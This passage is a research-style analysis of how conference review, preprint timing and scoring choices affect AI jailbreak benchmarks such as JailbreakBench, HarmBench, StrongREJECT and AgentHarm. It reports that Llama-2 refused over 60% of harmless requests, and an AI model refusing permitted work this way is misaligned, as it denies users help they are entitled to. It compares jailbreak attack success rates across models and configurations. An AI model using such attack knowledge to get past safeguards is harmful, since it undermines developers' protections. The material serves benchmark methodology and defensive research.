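Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference in which score changes depended only on a review's initial score and its distance from the other reviews. They drew the changes from real reviews in similar positions. For 2025, the simulated changes replaced 21% of the papers in the top 32%, compared with 26% in the real scores. The simulated changes also made the selection worse. Before them, 61.3% of the selected papers belonged in the top 32%, meaning they would rank that high if many independent reviewers assessed them. Afterward, 57.7% did. That ranking could still be wrong, because reviewers can share a mistaken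 view.

The simulation shows that a large reshuffling of papers is no evidence that reviewers learned anything. It doesn't show that replies contributed only the remaining five points. Some of the real changes it drew on were probably responses to good replies, but the simulation assigned them without regard to which papers had earned them.

A reply to reviewers may get a borderline benchmark paper accepted, but it will seldom save one that all the reviewers dislike. In 2025, ICLR accepted 26% of papers just above the middle of the first-round ranking and 0.3% of those in the bottom tenth.

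### What fits into five days

Suppose the bank-fraud team from the earlier example, whose three investigators each need five minutes per answer, has also built an automatic judge. The team receives its NeurIPS reviews on Wednesday 22 July and wants to post its main reply by Monday 27 July, when the discussion opens. Each investigator then has at most four working days, for a combined 96 hours. If the team uses the whole period until 3 August, each has nine working days, for a combined 216 hours.

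| Reviewer's request | Work needed | By 27 July? | By 3 August? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add five models, scored by the automatic judge | 500 answers, probably a few hours of computing | Yes | Yes |
| Check the judge against experts on 100 answers | 25 expert hours | Yes | Yes |
| Relabel the original 300 answers under a new definition of harm | 75 expert hours, plus time to write and test the definition | Unlikely | Possibly |
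| Add five models, with experts reading every answer | 125 expert hours | No | Yes, if the experts are free |
| Add malware, with specialists to write and label the tasks | Recruitment, writing and labelling | No | Very unlikely |

Running more models is cheap as well as quick. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a Princeton leaderboard, lists the cost of running six models from 2024 on the AgentHarm tasks. The harmful tasks cost from $0.11 for GPT-4o mini to $17.42 for o1, and their harmless counterparts cost from $0.14 to $70.10 for the same two models. Running all six models on both sets cost $113.35. These figures cover only model usage fees, and a newer model that reasons at length could cost more. But if the investigators charge $100 an hour, checking the judge on 100 answers would cost $2,500, about 22 times as much as running all six models.

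Changing the definition of harm is slow because so much else depends on it. Suppose a reviewer argues that a script for a fake bank call should count as harmful only if it would get a scammer past the bank's first security question. The team would have to write a new rule, check that the investigators apply it consistently, relabel the answers, adjust the judge, and score every model again. A language model could apply the new rule overnight, but the team would still need the investigators to check its work.

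A new study with human participants is harder still. When such a study is a paper's main contribution, NeurIPS requires documentation from an ethics board or its equivalent and confirmation that participants received fair pay. A team that first thought of the study on 22 July would probably still be waiting for approval when the discussion closed.

Authors may benefit from taking a few extra days to reply. At ICLR 2025, nearly a third of authors' first messages posted between six and 12 days after the reviews came out were followed by a higher score. The share was lower for very early and very late messages. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that the early replies were rushed or concerned very low-scoring papers. The better results in the middle are also consistent with authors using the time to run experiments, although nobody has checked this for benchmark papers.

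### More rows or a better measure

These costs and deadlines suggest that researchers use the rebuttal period more often to add rows to a benchmark's results table than to improve what the benchmark measures. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have counted what researchers add in their replies about safety benchmarks.

One detail in the ICLR data is consistent with this. When reviewers raised their overall rating in 2025, only 12% also changed their soundness score, so a paper can evidently get a higher rating without a higher soundness score. This is weak evidence, though, because reviewers may not bother to update the component scores.

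The rules may also discourage bigger changes. If an ICLR team adds results for five models, the paper is clearly still the same one. But if the team redefines harm and relabels everything, reviewers may decide that the paper now differs too much from the original and ignore the changes. This is a reasonable protection against half-finished submissions, but it makes fixing a basic problem with the measure during review risky.

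A researcher could test the inference on one year's safety benchmarks at ICLR by counting the changes that authors made during review. The count would separate added models and attacks from added expert labels, corrected items and changed definitions. Where the original drafts no longer exist, the authors' replies often list what they added.

Some quick additions do improve the measure. On the Princeton leaderboard, Llama 3.1 405B has the lowest harm score of the six models, at 7.48%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.64%. Llama's score is low partly because it is a less capable agent. It completed only 27% of the harmless tasks, compared with 75% for Claude, and scored 38% on the harmful tasks it attempted, compared with 92% for Claude. Claude also refused more of the harmful tasks, 88% against 80%, so the harm score alone doesn't show that Llama is the safest.

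A reviewer who asked for the harmless tasks as a control would have made the table much easier to interpret. Running them on Llama cost $2.46, and the work would fit into five days if the team already had suitable harmless tasks or could make them with small changes to the harmful ones. The expert check on 100 answers would also fit, since it takes each investigator about a day, and it might show that the judge misses half the harmful answers.

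Replies can also correct mistakes. A reviewer may notice that two models ran under different settings, or that an ambiguous prompt has no harmful reading. The team can rerun the models or drop the prompt and report the corrected result within days. A reply that points to the relevant table may also stop reviewers from rejecting a sound benchmark because they misread the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that public scores can't show how often either kind of correction happens.

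Authors can also decline a request. Gao and colleagues rated the quality of authors' replies to about 300 criticisms. In the strong replies, authors were specific and often disagreed with the reviewer, explaining why a request was hard to meet or beyond the scope of the work. In the weak ones, they tended to be polite and promise improvements without details. These ratings were subjective judgments of quality, so they don't show that refusing a request leads to higher scores from reviewers.

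### The disrupted discussion at ICLR 2026

A data leak at ICLR 2026 offers a partial test of how much the rebuttal period matters. On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, the organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers. ICLR said that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that people may have been exploiting the bug since 11 November.

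ICLR's organisers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair. According to their retrospective, they asked the new chairs to use the existing exchanges to infer what would have happened if the discussion had continued normally.

The disruption therefore cancelled the score changes but kept the replies. A benchmark team that had posted results for five more models by 27 November might still persuade the new area chair, but it lost any score increase those results had earned from a reviewer.

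ICLR's organisers found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that their approach had worked, but they published no figures for the comparison. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision in 2026, compared with 40% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. These overall rates can't show whether the approach worked, because a conference can accept quite different papers while keeping its acceptance rate steady.

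A better test would be how well the first-round scores predicted the decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues calculated this for the two previous years, again using AUC, the chance that an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one. The AUC for first-round averages was 0.877 in 2024 and 0.870 in 2025, compared with 0.941 and 0.944 for final averages. If the first-round scores predicted the 2026 decisions much better than before, the new chairs probably relied more on the initial reviews and gave replies less weight. A similar AUC would suggest that the chairs could do much of what reviewers normally do when they change their scores. ICLR also changed its rating scale in 2026, which would complicate the comparison.

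The area chairs' written summaries might reveal more about benchmarks in particular. With the scores reset, the chairs had to assess the replies themselves, and some may have recorded whether the extra models or a better check of the judge convinced them.

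## Preprints and the rules on concurrent work

By the time reviewers first read a benchmark paper, other researchers may already be using the benchmark. Authors can post a preprint on arXiv, a public archive without peer review, as soon as they have a draft. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML allow this, although their reviewing is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's names.

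The conferences rely mostly on reviewers' restraint. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints, though coming across one doesn't disqualify them, and warns authors that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break the rules. ICML asks reviewers not to seek out authors' identities, and ICLR recommends that a reviewer who sees an arXiv version ignore it. This guidance is hard to follow with a benchmark, because a careful reviewer will search for similar benchmarks and probably find the preprint and its leaderboard.

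### Users before reviewers

Chao and colleagues posted the first version of JailbreakBench on 28 March 2024. According to a later version, within two months two papers had reused its collection of attack prompts, one had reused its judge prompt, six had used its behaviours, and the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 had also used the benchmark. NeurIPS sent main-track authors their reviews on 30 July that year, so JailbreakBench probably had about ten users roughly two months before its authors read a review.

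Some choices in a benchmark become hard to change once other groups use it. Suppose the bank-fraud team posts its 100 requests in March, and other groups publish scores for ten models. In July a reviewer points out that 15 of the requests are ambiguous, and the team replaces them. A model that had answered 40 of the original 100 could now score anywhere from 25 to 55, even though the model hasn't changed. The team can rerun the ten models, but it can't correct the papers that other groups have published. It may decide to keep the ambiguous requests, or to publish a second version alongside the first and hope that readers notice which one a paper used.

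Replacing the judge is easier if someone has kept the models' responses. JailbreakBench stores the prompts and responses for each attack that researchers submit, so a new judge can rescore the old responses. New behaviours would require new attacks. The optimised-text attack used an average of 256,000 queries per behaviour on Vicuna and Llama-2, so replacing 15 behaviours would take nearly four million queries per model for that attack alone.

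The target models can become fixed in the same way. Chao and colleagues suggest that anyone submitting a new attack include prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2, so readers can compare it directly with earlier attacks. The advice is sensible, but each submission that follows it adds another reason to keep two models from 2023 in the benchmark.

Early posting also has advantages. Readers can report mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and a team can find out whether anyone is interested in its benchmark before putting more into it. A preprint also gives authors a public date, which NeurIPS names as one purpose of its policy. That date may determine whether rivals have to compare their work with the new benchmark.

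### When recent work counts

Conferences set a cut-off for concurrent work because nobody can compare a paper with one that appeared the week before the deadline. Their current guides differ most in how they treat papers that exist only as preprints.

| Conference | Paper deadline | Work is concurrent if it appeared | Older work available only as a preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Counts like a published paper |
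| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | At a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July 2025 | No comparison required |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | In public less than two months before the deadline | Depends on the practice of the subfield |

NeurIPS says it won't reject submissions because of how they compare with concurrent work. Authors should still cite and discuss that work, and run experimental comparisons where feasible. A paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work whatever its date. Area chairs decide the finer points, including when a paper counts as having appeared. The rule is in the main track handbook, and the example below assumes that the Evaluations and Datasets track applies it too.

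ICLR is more lenient towards authors. It doesn't count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue, so authors may be excused for not knowing about a paper that is only on arXiv, however old it is. The guide strongly encourages authors to cite such papers if they know of them. Reviewers may point the papers out, but a missing comparison "cannot be a basis for rejection".

At ICML, authors don't have to discuss work that became public less than two months before the deadline. For older work that hasn't been peer reviewed, ICML asks reviewers to follow the best practices of the subfield, with help from the area chair. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that a team can't call a recent paper concurrent if one of its members co-wrote it, unless the paper is a preprint of the submission itself.

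These rules limit the grounds for rejection or what authors must discuss, but they leave reviewers fairly free to ask for more. ICLR lets reviewers request additional experiments that are limited in scope and don't significantly change the submission. A reviewer could therefore ask how the benchmark's models behave under a month-old attack. The authors are entitled to decline, but a team with a borderline score may well run the attack anyway.

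### An attack on either side of the cut-off

Suppose the bank-fraud team has tested five attacks and is about to submit. Another group posts a sixth attack on arXiv, either two days before the conference's cut-off or two days after it.

| Submission to | Preprint posted two days before | Preprint posted two days after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 27 February: prior work, so a reviewer can count its absence against the paper | 3 March: the team should cite it and run it if feasible, but its absence is not grounds for rejection |
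| ICLR 2026 | 22 July: no comparison required | 26 July: no comparison required |
| ICML 2026 | 26 November: depends on the subfield and the area chair | 30 November: no discussion required |

The four days between the two dates matter at NeurIPS, may matter at ICML and don't matter at ICLR. They would matter at ICLR if the attack had come out at a peer-reviewed conference instead, because the team would then be expected to deal with it if it was published on 22 July but not if it was published on 26 July. An attack published on 26 July would count as concurrent at ICLR even if it had already been on arXiv for a year.

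What is feasible at NeurIPS depends on how the team scores answers. Running the sixth attack on three models would add 75 hours of reading for the fraud investigators, so a team that relies on experts has a better excuse for leaving out a recent attack than a team with an automatic judge.

ICLR's rule can leave the required baselines quite old. Under ICLR's 2027 timetable, authors who submit an attack on 16 September 2026 learn the decision on 9 December, 12 weeks later. If another conference ran on the same timetable and a two-month window applied, other authors wouldn't have to compare with the attack until nearly five months after its submission. Most teams probably compare with well-known preprints anyway, because a safety benchmark that omits the strongest public attack isn't very convincing.

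However, there are good reasons not to require teams to test against attacks from preprints. A preprint may exaggerate an attack's success rate, which Souly and colleagues found was common for jailbreaks, and its code may not work. A small team could spend its last month before the deadline reproducing attacks that turn out to be weak. The ICLR rule protects such a team, but it also lets another team ignore an attack that everyone in the field knows about.

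One attack in JailbreakBench shows how much a few days can matter. The benchmark's leaderboard dates it to 2 April 2024, five days after the first version of JailbreakBench. It combines a hand-written prompt template with a random search for text to add to it. The later version of JailbreakBench includes it alongside the three original attacks:

| Target model | Best success rate among the three original attacks | Success rate of the April attack |
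| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 90% | 89% |
| Llama-2 | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 78% |

Leaving out the April attack would make Llama-2 look almost immune to jailbreaks, rather than about as vulnerable as Vicuna. A benchmark submitted at the end of May 2024 under a two-month rule could have left the attack out and still met the conference's requirements. The JailbreakBench team could not have used that exemption under ICML's current rule, because three of the team's members, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, had written the attack paper.

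### How JailbreakBench changed

The fifth version of the JailbreakBench preprint appeared on 31 October 2024, after NeurIPS had accepted the paper. Several parts of the benchmark changed between the early version and a later one. If an added attack or judge didn't exist when the first version came out, that is enough to explain why it was added later. Otherwise, somebody changed their mind, found the time or asked for it.

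| Part | Early version | Later version | Possible by 28 March 2024? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse behaviours | 100, of which 55 original | 100, of which 55 original | – |
| Target models | Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | The same four | – |
| Attacks | Three | Four | No, the fourth dates from April |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Llama-3-70B | No, Meta released it in April |
| Defences | Two | Five | Yes, for at least one of the three additions |
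| Labelled pairs for choosing the judge | 100 | 300 | Yes |
| Harmless requests | None | 100, matched by topic to the harmful ones | Yes |
| Abstract's description of the behaviours | New | Partly original, partly from earlier work | Yes |

With the new judge, Chao and colleagues no longer had to give up accuracy to use an open model. On the larger set of 300 labelled pairs, Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, against 90.3% for GPT-4 and 72.0% for the original Llama Guard. It missed 5.5% of the jailbreaks, while Llama Guard missed 60.9%. The team also barred new submissions from using this judge while developing an attack or defence, so that nobody could tune a method to its mistakes.

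A judge that misses fewer jailbreaks should produce higher success rates on the same answers. But the success rate of the attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request fell from 82% to 69% on Vicuna, from 50% to 34% on GPT-4 and from 4% to zero on Llama-2. The team probably also changed something else, such as the attack's settings or the answers it collected. A reader who compared only the success rates could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the models.

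Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%, so Llama-2's resistance to the original attacks may come partly from refusing anything that sounds suspicious. Chao and colleagues describe this test as a simple check and note that some of the "harmless" requests are borderline, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer them.

The dates make it less likely that conference reviewers prompted these additions. Reviewers could reasonably have asked for several of them, such as more human labels and a control for excessive refusal, and the team could have added both within weeks. But the passage about early users says that two months had passed since the first version, which places it around the beginning of June 2024, and at least one of the papers it lists came out that month. If the team made the other changes at about the same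 time, it made them before any NeurIPS reviewer had commented.

The team could still have made the changes with reviewers in mind. It had called the early version "version 0", so it evidently planned to improve the benchmark, and a submission deadline is a good reason to finish improvements. But user feedback could have led to the same changes. The public NeurIPS reviews would show whether reviewers asked for anything that appears only in the October version.

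The behaviours and target models, the parts other researchers need to compare results, stayed the same. This fits the idea that early users make a benchmark harder to change, but it is only one case, and the team may simply have been satisfied with its 100 behaviours.

### The HarmBench correction

Readers of a preprint can also do some of the work of reviewers. A public collection of jailbreak prompts was one of JailbreakBench's main contributions, so the mistaken statement that HarmBench did not include its jailbreak prompts had helped to distinguish the two benchmarks, which overlap a good deal.

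The HarmBench team had in fact released its prompts on 26 February 2024, 31 days before the first JailbreakBench preprint. In the corrected text, Chao and colleagues say that JailbreakBench differs from HarmBench in its focus on defences added around a model and on attacks adapted to those defences. It standardises how researchers test defences but not the attack code, because different defences may require different attacks.

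According to the acknowledgements, the HarmBench team gave feedback on earlier versions. The acknowledgements don't describe the feedback, but the HarmBench team was the group most likely to notice this mistake. If the team did point it out, the preprint led to the correction of a mistake that conference reviewers might have missed, since they would have had to know about a data release that came after the paper.

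NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML go by the paper's date, which leaves a gap in the rules because a benchmark's prompts, code or labels can come out weeks later. HarmBench would count as prior work under the NeurIPS rule whichever date was used, because JailbreakBench had drawn on it. If two benchmarks were developed independently, an area chair might have to decide whether to use the date of the paper or the date of the prompts.

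### The dates of AgentHarm

AgentHarm's first preprint appeared four days before ICLR's reviewers began work in October 2024. Submissions had already closed, so readers of the preprint could not influence the version that reviewers read. Comments from users and reviewers would have arrived during the same weeks, which makes their effects harder to tell apart. JailbreakBench, by contrast, had been public for about two months before its submission.

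The third version came out shortly before the conference in April 2025, six months after the second. The reviews, the discussion and the decision all took place between the two versions, with the decision about three months before the third. Developers also released several important models during those six months. If the April version includes a model from December 2024, the authors may have added it just to keep the paper current. A model that was already available in September 2024 but appears only in the April version is better evidence that a reviewer asked for it, especially if the authors promised it in a reply.

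The same reasoning applies to the other parts of the benchmark. A new attack may have been added only because it came out in the meantime, but a rewritten task or a corrected scoring rule usually doesn't depend on recent events. Rewrites and corrections are therefore the best places to look for reviewers' influence, although the authors or users could also have found the faults. In many cases, ICLR's public reviews can show whether a reviewer pointed them out.

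### Preprints and acceptance

If preprints improved a paper's chances of acceptance, authors would have another reason to release benchmarks early. *De-anonymization of authors through arXiv submissions during double-blind review* (Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) found that, among submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020, papers by well-known authors tended to be accepted more often if they were on arXiv before the review. One explanation is that reviewers recognised the names and judged those papers more leniently.

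Reputation makes such comparisons difficult, however. Well-known researchers may post more of their papers and also write better ones. Suppose that 200 papers come from well-known teams and 200 from other teams, and that posting a preprint has no effect whatsoever:

| Teams | Papers with a preprint | Accepted | Papers without a preprint | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known | 140 | 70 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
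| Other | 60 | 15 (25%) | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| All | 200 | 85 (42.5%) | 200 | 65 (32.5%) |

Papers with preprints do ten points better overall, even though the preprint makes no difference within either group. Comparing teams of similar reputation removes this error, but teams may also post only their strongest papers early.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to address both problems in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*. They analyzed ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022, adjusted for topic and authors, and used later citations to correct for differences in quality. They concluded that early posting may have a small effect on acceptance, and found no significant difference in that effect between authors grouped by citations or by the rank of their institution.

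This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but the correction works only if early posting does not raise citations much. That assumption is doubtful for benchmarks. JailbreakBench gained users within two months of its first preprint, and some of them might have chosen another benchmark if JailbreakBench had appeared only after the NeurIPS decision in September. Neither study reports separate results for safety benchmarks.

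In a survey of ICML 2021 reviewers reported in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022), more than a third admitted to having searched online for a paper assigned to them. Some were probably checking for related work rather than trying to identify the authors. If a benchmark is already in use, a search may reveal its users as well as its authors, and a reviewer could reasonably treat those users as evidence that the benchmark is worth publishing.

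## Attack success rates and the demand for comparable numbers

A team that adds a model or an attack to a jailbreak benchmark usually reports the result in its paper as one more attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

Attack success rates fit easily into a table with models across the top and attacks down the side. Readers can see which attack did best on each model, average the rows or columns, and rank the results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) ranked both models and attacks this way. A fraud investigator's notes on what a chatbot got wrong about bank security are much harder to rank.

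### Three standards in 2024

Before 2024, research groups tended to calculate attack success rates in their own ways. Mazeika and colleagues found nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers, which rarely compared the same attacks. Changing only the number of tokens the target model generated could shift the rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different numbers.

Three groups tried to fix this within about two months. HarmBench and StrongREJECT appeared in February 2024 and JailbreakBench in March, and all three later went through review at ICML or NeurIPS. HarmBench was the largest, with 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attacks and 33 target models. It set the answer length at 512 tokens, supplied a judge, and reserved 410 behaviours as a test set that nobody was allowed to use for tuning an attack or defence. StrongREJECT had 313 requests that the main developers' policies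 prohibited and their models refused.

The new standards also differed. JailbreakBench's default answer length is less than a third of HarmBench's. More importantly, HarmBench counts an answer as a success if it is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its general ability.

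StrongREJECT scores how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing but useless answer counts as a full success in HarmBench but scores close to zero in StrongREJECT. The first rule would suit a developer checking whether safety training holds, and the second would suit someone estimating how much a criminal could gain. But a reader who sees 60% in one paper and 20% in another can't tell from the percentages whether the models differ or only the scoring rules do.

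### The exaggerated claims

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT partly because they had failed to reproduce published results. One 2023 paper had reported an attack with a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When they ran the attack and read the full answers, they found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

To find out how common this was, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, covering 17 attacks, and took the median rating of each answer. They also scored the same answers with automatic judges. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

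| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier paper's instructions | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the worse attacks above the better ones.

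A likely reason is that attacks that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found. They applied 37 attacks to a model without safety training, which would have answered the requests anyway, so any loss of quality had to come from the attack. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most, which a judge that checks only for refusal would miss.

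The effectiveness of most individual attacks had been exaggerated, but that doesn't mean the models were safe. A few attacks worked well, and picking the best attack for each request gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models.

The team that designed the StrongREJECT judge also ran this comparison, so independent tests are useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 answers labelled by people. JADES, a newer judge, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench's judge had the lowest F1, a score that penalizes both missed successes and false alarms.

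Chao and colleagues had found the opposite order in 2024, when the judge they chose for JailbreakBench agreed with experts on 90.7% of examples and HarmBench's judge on 78.3%. But Mu ran the JailbreakBench instructions on a different language model, and a third of Chao and colleagues' examples were harmless, and the HarmBench judge made many of its mistakes on those. JADES may also have had an advantage, because its creators had assembled the 400 answers. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

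### How judge errors change the rate

The effect of these errors is easy to calculate. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its true-positive rate), and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes (its false-positive rate). On average,

observed rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes. If the judge also counts 10% of the failures as successes, the observed success rate is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 26%. If it counts 30% of the failures as successes, the observed rate is 42%. False positives have a large effect here because failures outnumber successes four to one.

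These error rates are realistic. Chao and colleagues measured the errors of several judges on their 300 labelled examples. If the same errors applied to an attack with a true rate of 20%, the judges would report very different results:

| Judge | Successes recognised (t) | Failures miscounted (f) | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 90.9% | 64.2% | 70% |
| HarmBench | 87.3% | 26.8% | 39% |
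| Llama-3-70B | 94.5% | 11.6% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 90.9% | 10.0% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 39.1% | 9.0% | 15% |

The formula can also be written as f + (t − f)·p, so a model that never gives a harmful answer would still score f. The measured gap between two attacks is the real gap multiplied by t − f, which is why the gap shrank in the earlier example with Llama Guard's error rates.

A team that knows both error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (observed − f) / (t − f), where t is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. For the judge that miscounts 30% of failures, this turns 42% back into 20%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in f. A team that believed f was 25% when it was 30% would get 26%.

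Errors can also cancel out, so the total looks right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Mu tested the judges on a second set of 330 answers, none of them refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successes. The published accuracy figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge found 55 of these, missed 18 and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. It would report an ASR of 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%, although more than a third of its "successes" were failures. On an attack with fewer real successes, the judge would miss fewer, so the false alarms would inflate the rate more.

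### Repeated attempts

Many studies give an attack several tries at each request and count a success if any try works. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries per request | 5% chance per try | 1% chance per try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 392 | almost 100% | 98% |

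An attack can therefore go from 5% to 40% without getting any better.

Assuming that tries are independent is a strong assumption. Suppose that five of 100 requests always work and the other 95 never do. The success rate is 5% after one try and 5% after ten. Real benchmarks probably fall between this case and full independence, so a reader can't work out the ten-try rate from the one-try rate.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that mistakes 1% of failed answers for successes. If its mistakes are independent, then after 50 tries per request it would count an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests even if every answer was a failure. A team that checks its judge on single answers can easily miss this.

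### What makes two rates comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) sets out conditions under which a difference between two attack success rates is evidence about the relative safety of two systems or the relative strength of two attacks. It compares the problem to a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one. This doesn't show that the new treatment is better, even if both survival rates are accurate, because they cover different lengths of time.

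They call the first condition conceptual coherence: the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. To check this, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the benchmark represents, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how several attempts combine into one result. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each attack success rate to measure its underlying quantity accurately. If both conditions hold, the comparison is meaningful.

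A 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older one, but its own method was allowed 392 answers per request and the older one only a single answer. As the table above shows, even a 1% chance of success per answer would produce a success for nearly every request over 392 answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a request would work without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. A paper that proposes a new attack should at least show that the attack succeeds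 more often than simply repeating the request.

The second condition can fail because of the requests. That earlier study presented ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. Several requests only asked whether the model *could* do something, and answering such a question raises the ASR even though the model has done nothing wrong.

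A comparison of attack success rates can also fail because of the judge, even when two teams use the same one. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second.

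They therefore think standardising the set-up isn't enough. Even if every team used the same requests, answer length, number of tries and judge, the judge could still make different mistakes on different models. They point to results for the April 2024 attack that JailbreakBench later added. A rule-based judge gave it a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT judge gave it 64% and 36%. Either judge could have become the standard, and the choice would have decided which model looked safer.

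They also disagree with Mazeika and colleagues about answer length, which HarmBench treats as a setting to hold constant. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer doesn't normally make it harmless, so if the ASR falls as answers get longer, the judge is probably making different mistakes on long and short answers. Fixing the length at 512 tokens makes the results more consistent but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

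Chouldechova and colleagues make a convincing case about what can go wrong, but they chose well-known examples and did not estimate what share of published rankings are wrong. They also exclude work that aims only to show that a failure is possible, for which one genuine example is enough.

### One attack, many settings

Most attacks have adjustable settings, so a team that runs each attack only on its defaults may miss much of what the attack can do. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this could matter. They tested small open models against nine configurations of PAIR, which was already in JailbreakBench, and 36 of a method called bijection learning. They used 100 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench judge.

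| Attack and target model | Best configuration | Average configuration | Requests on which at least one worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

For PAIR, the last column combines only three of the nine configurations.

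Maple and colleagues propose that papers report two numbers alongside the best ASR. The first is Union Coverage, shown in the last column of the table. The second is the Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the gap between the best and average rates divided by the best rate, so it is zero when all configurations do equally well. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, this measure is 0.80 because the best configuration did about five times as well as the average one.

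Maple and colleagues argue that the best configuration's result leaves out requests on which only other configurations succeed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a defender who looked only at the best configuration would see 17 vulnerable requests out of 100 and miss another 26. Maple and colleagues agree that papers should keep reporting the best result, which could be considered the one that matters because an attacker will use whatever works.

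Both new numbers have problems. The average depends on which configurations the team includes, and many of the 36 almost never worked. A team could make an attack look more erratic by testing more bad settings. Union Coverage gives the attack up to 36 tries at each request and compares the result with a single try of the best configuration, so it mixes the benefit of varied settings with the benefit of repetition. Running the best configuration 36 times would help separate the two. The judge's false positives also accumulate. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes, 36 independent tries would produce at least one false success on about 30% of the requests where every try failed.

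### Rankings that reverse

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the answers with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models, were:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
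| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
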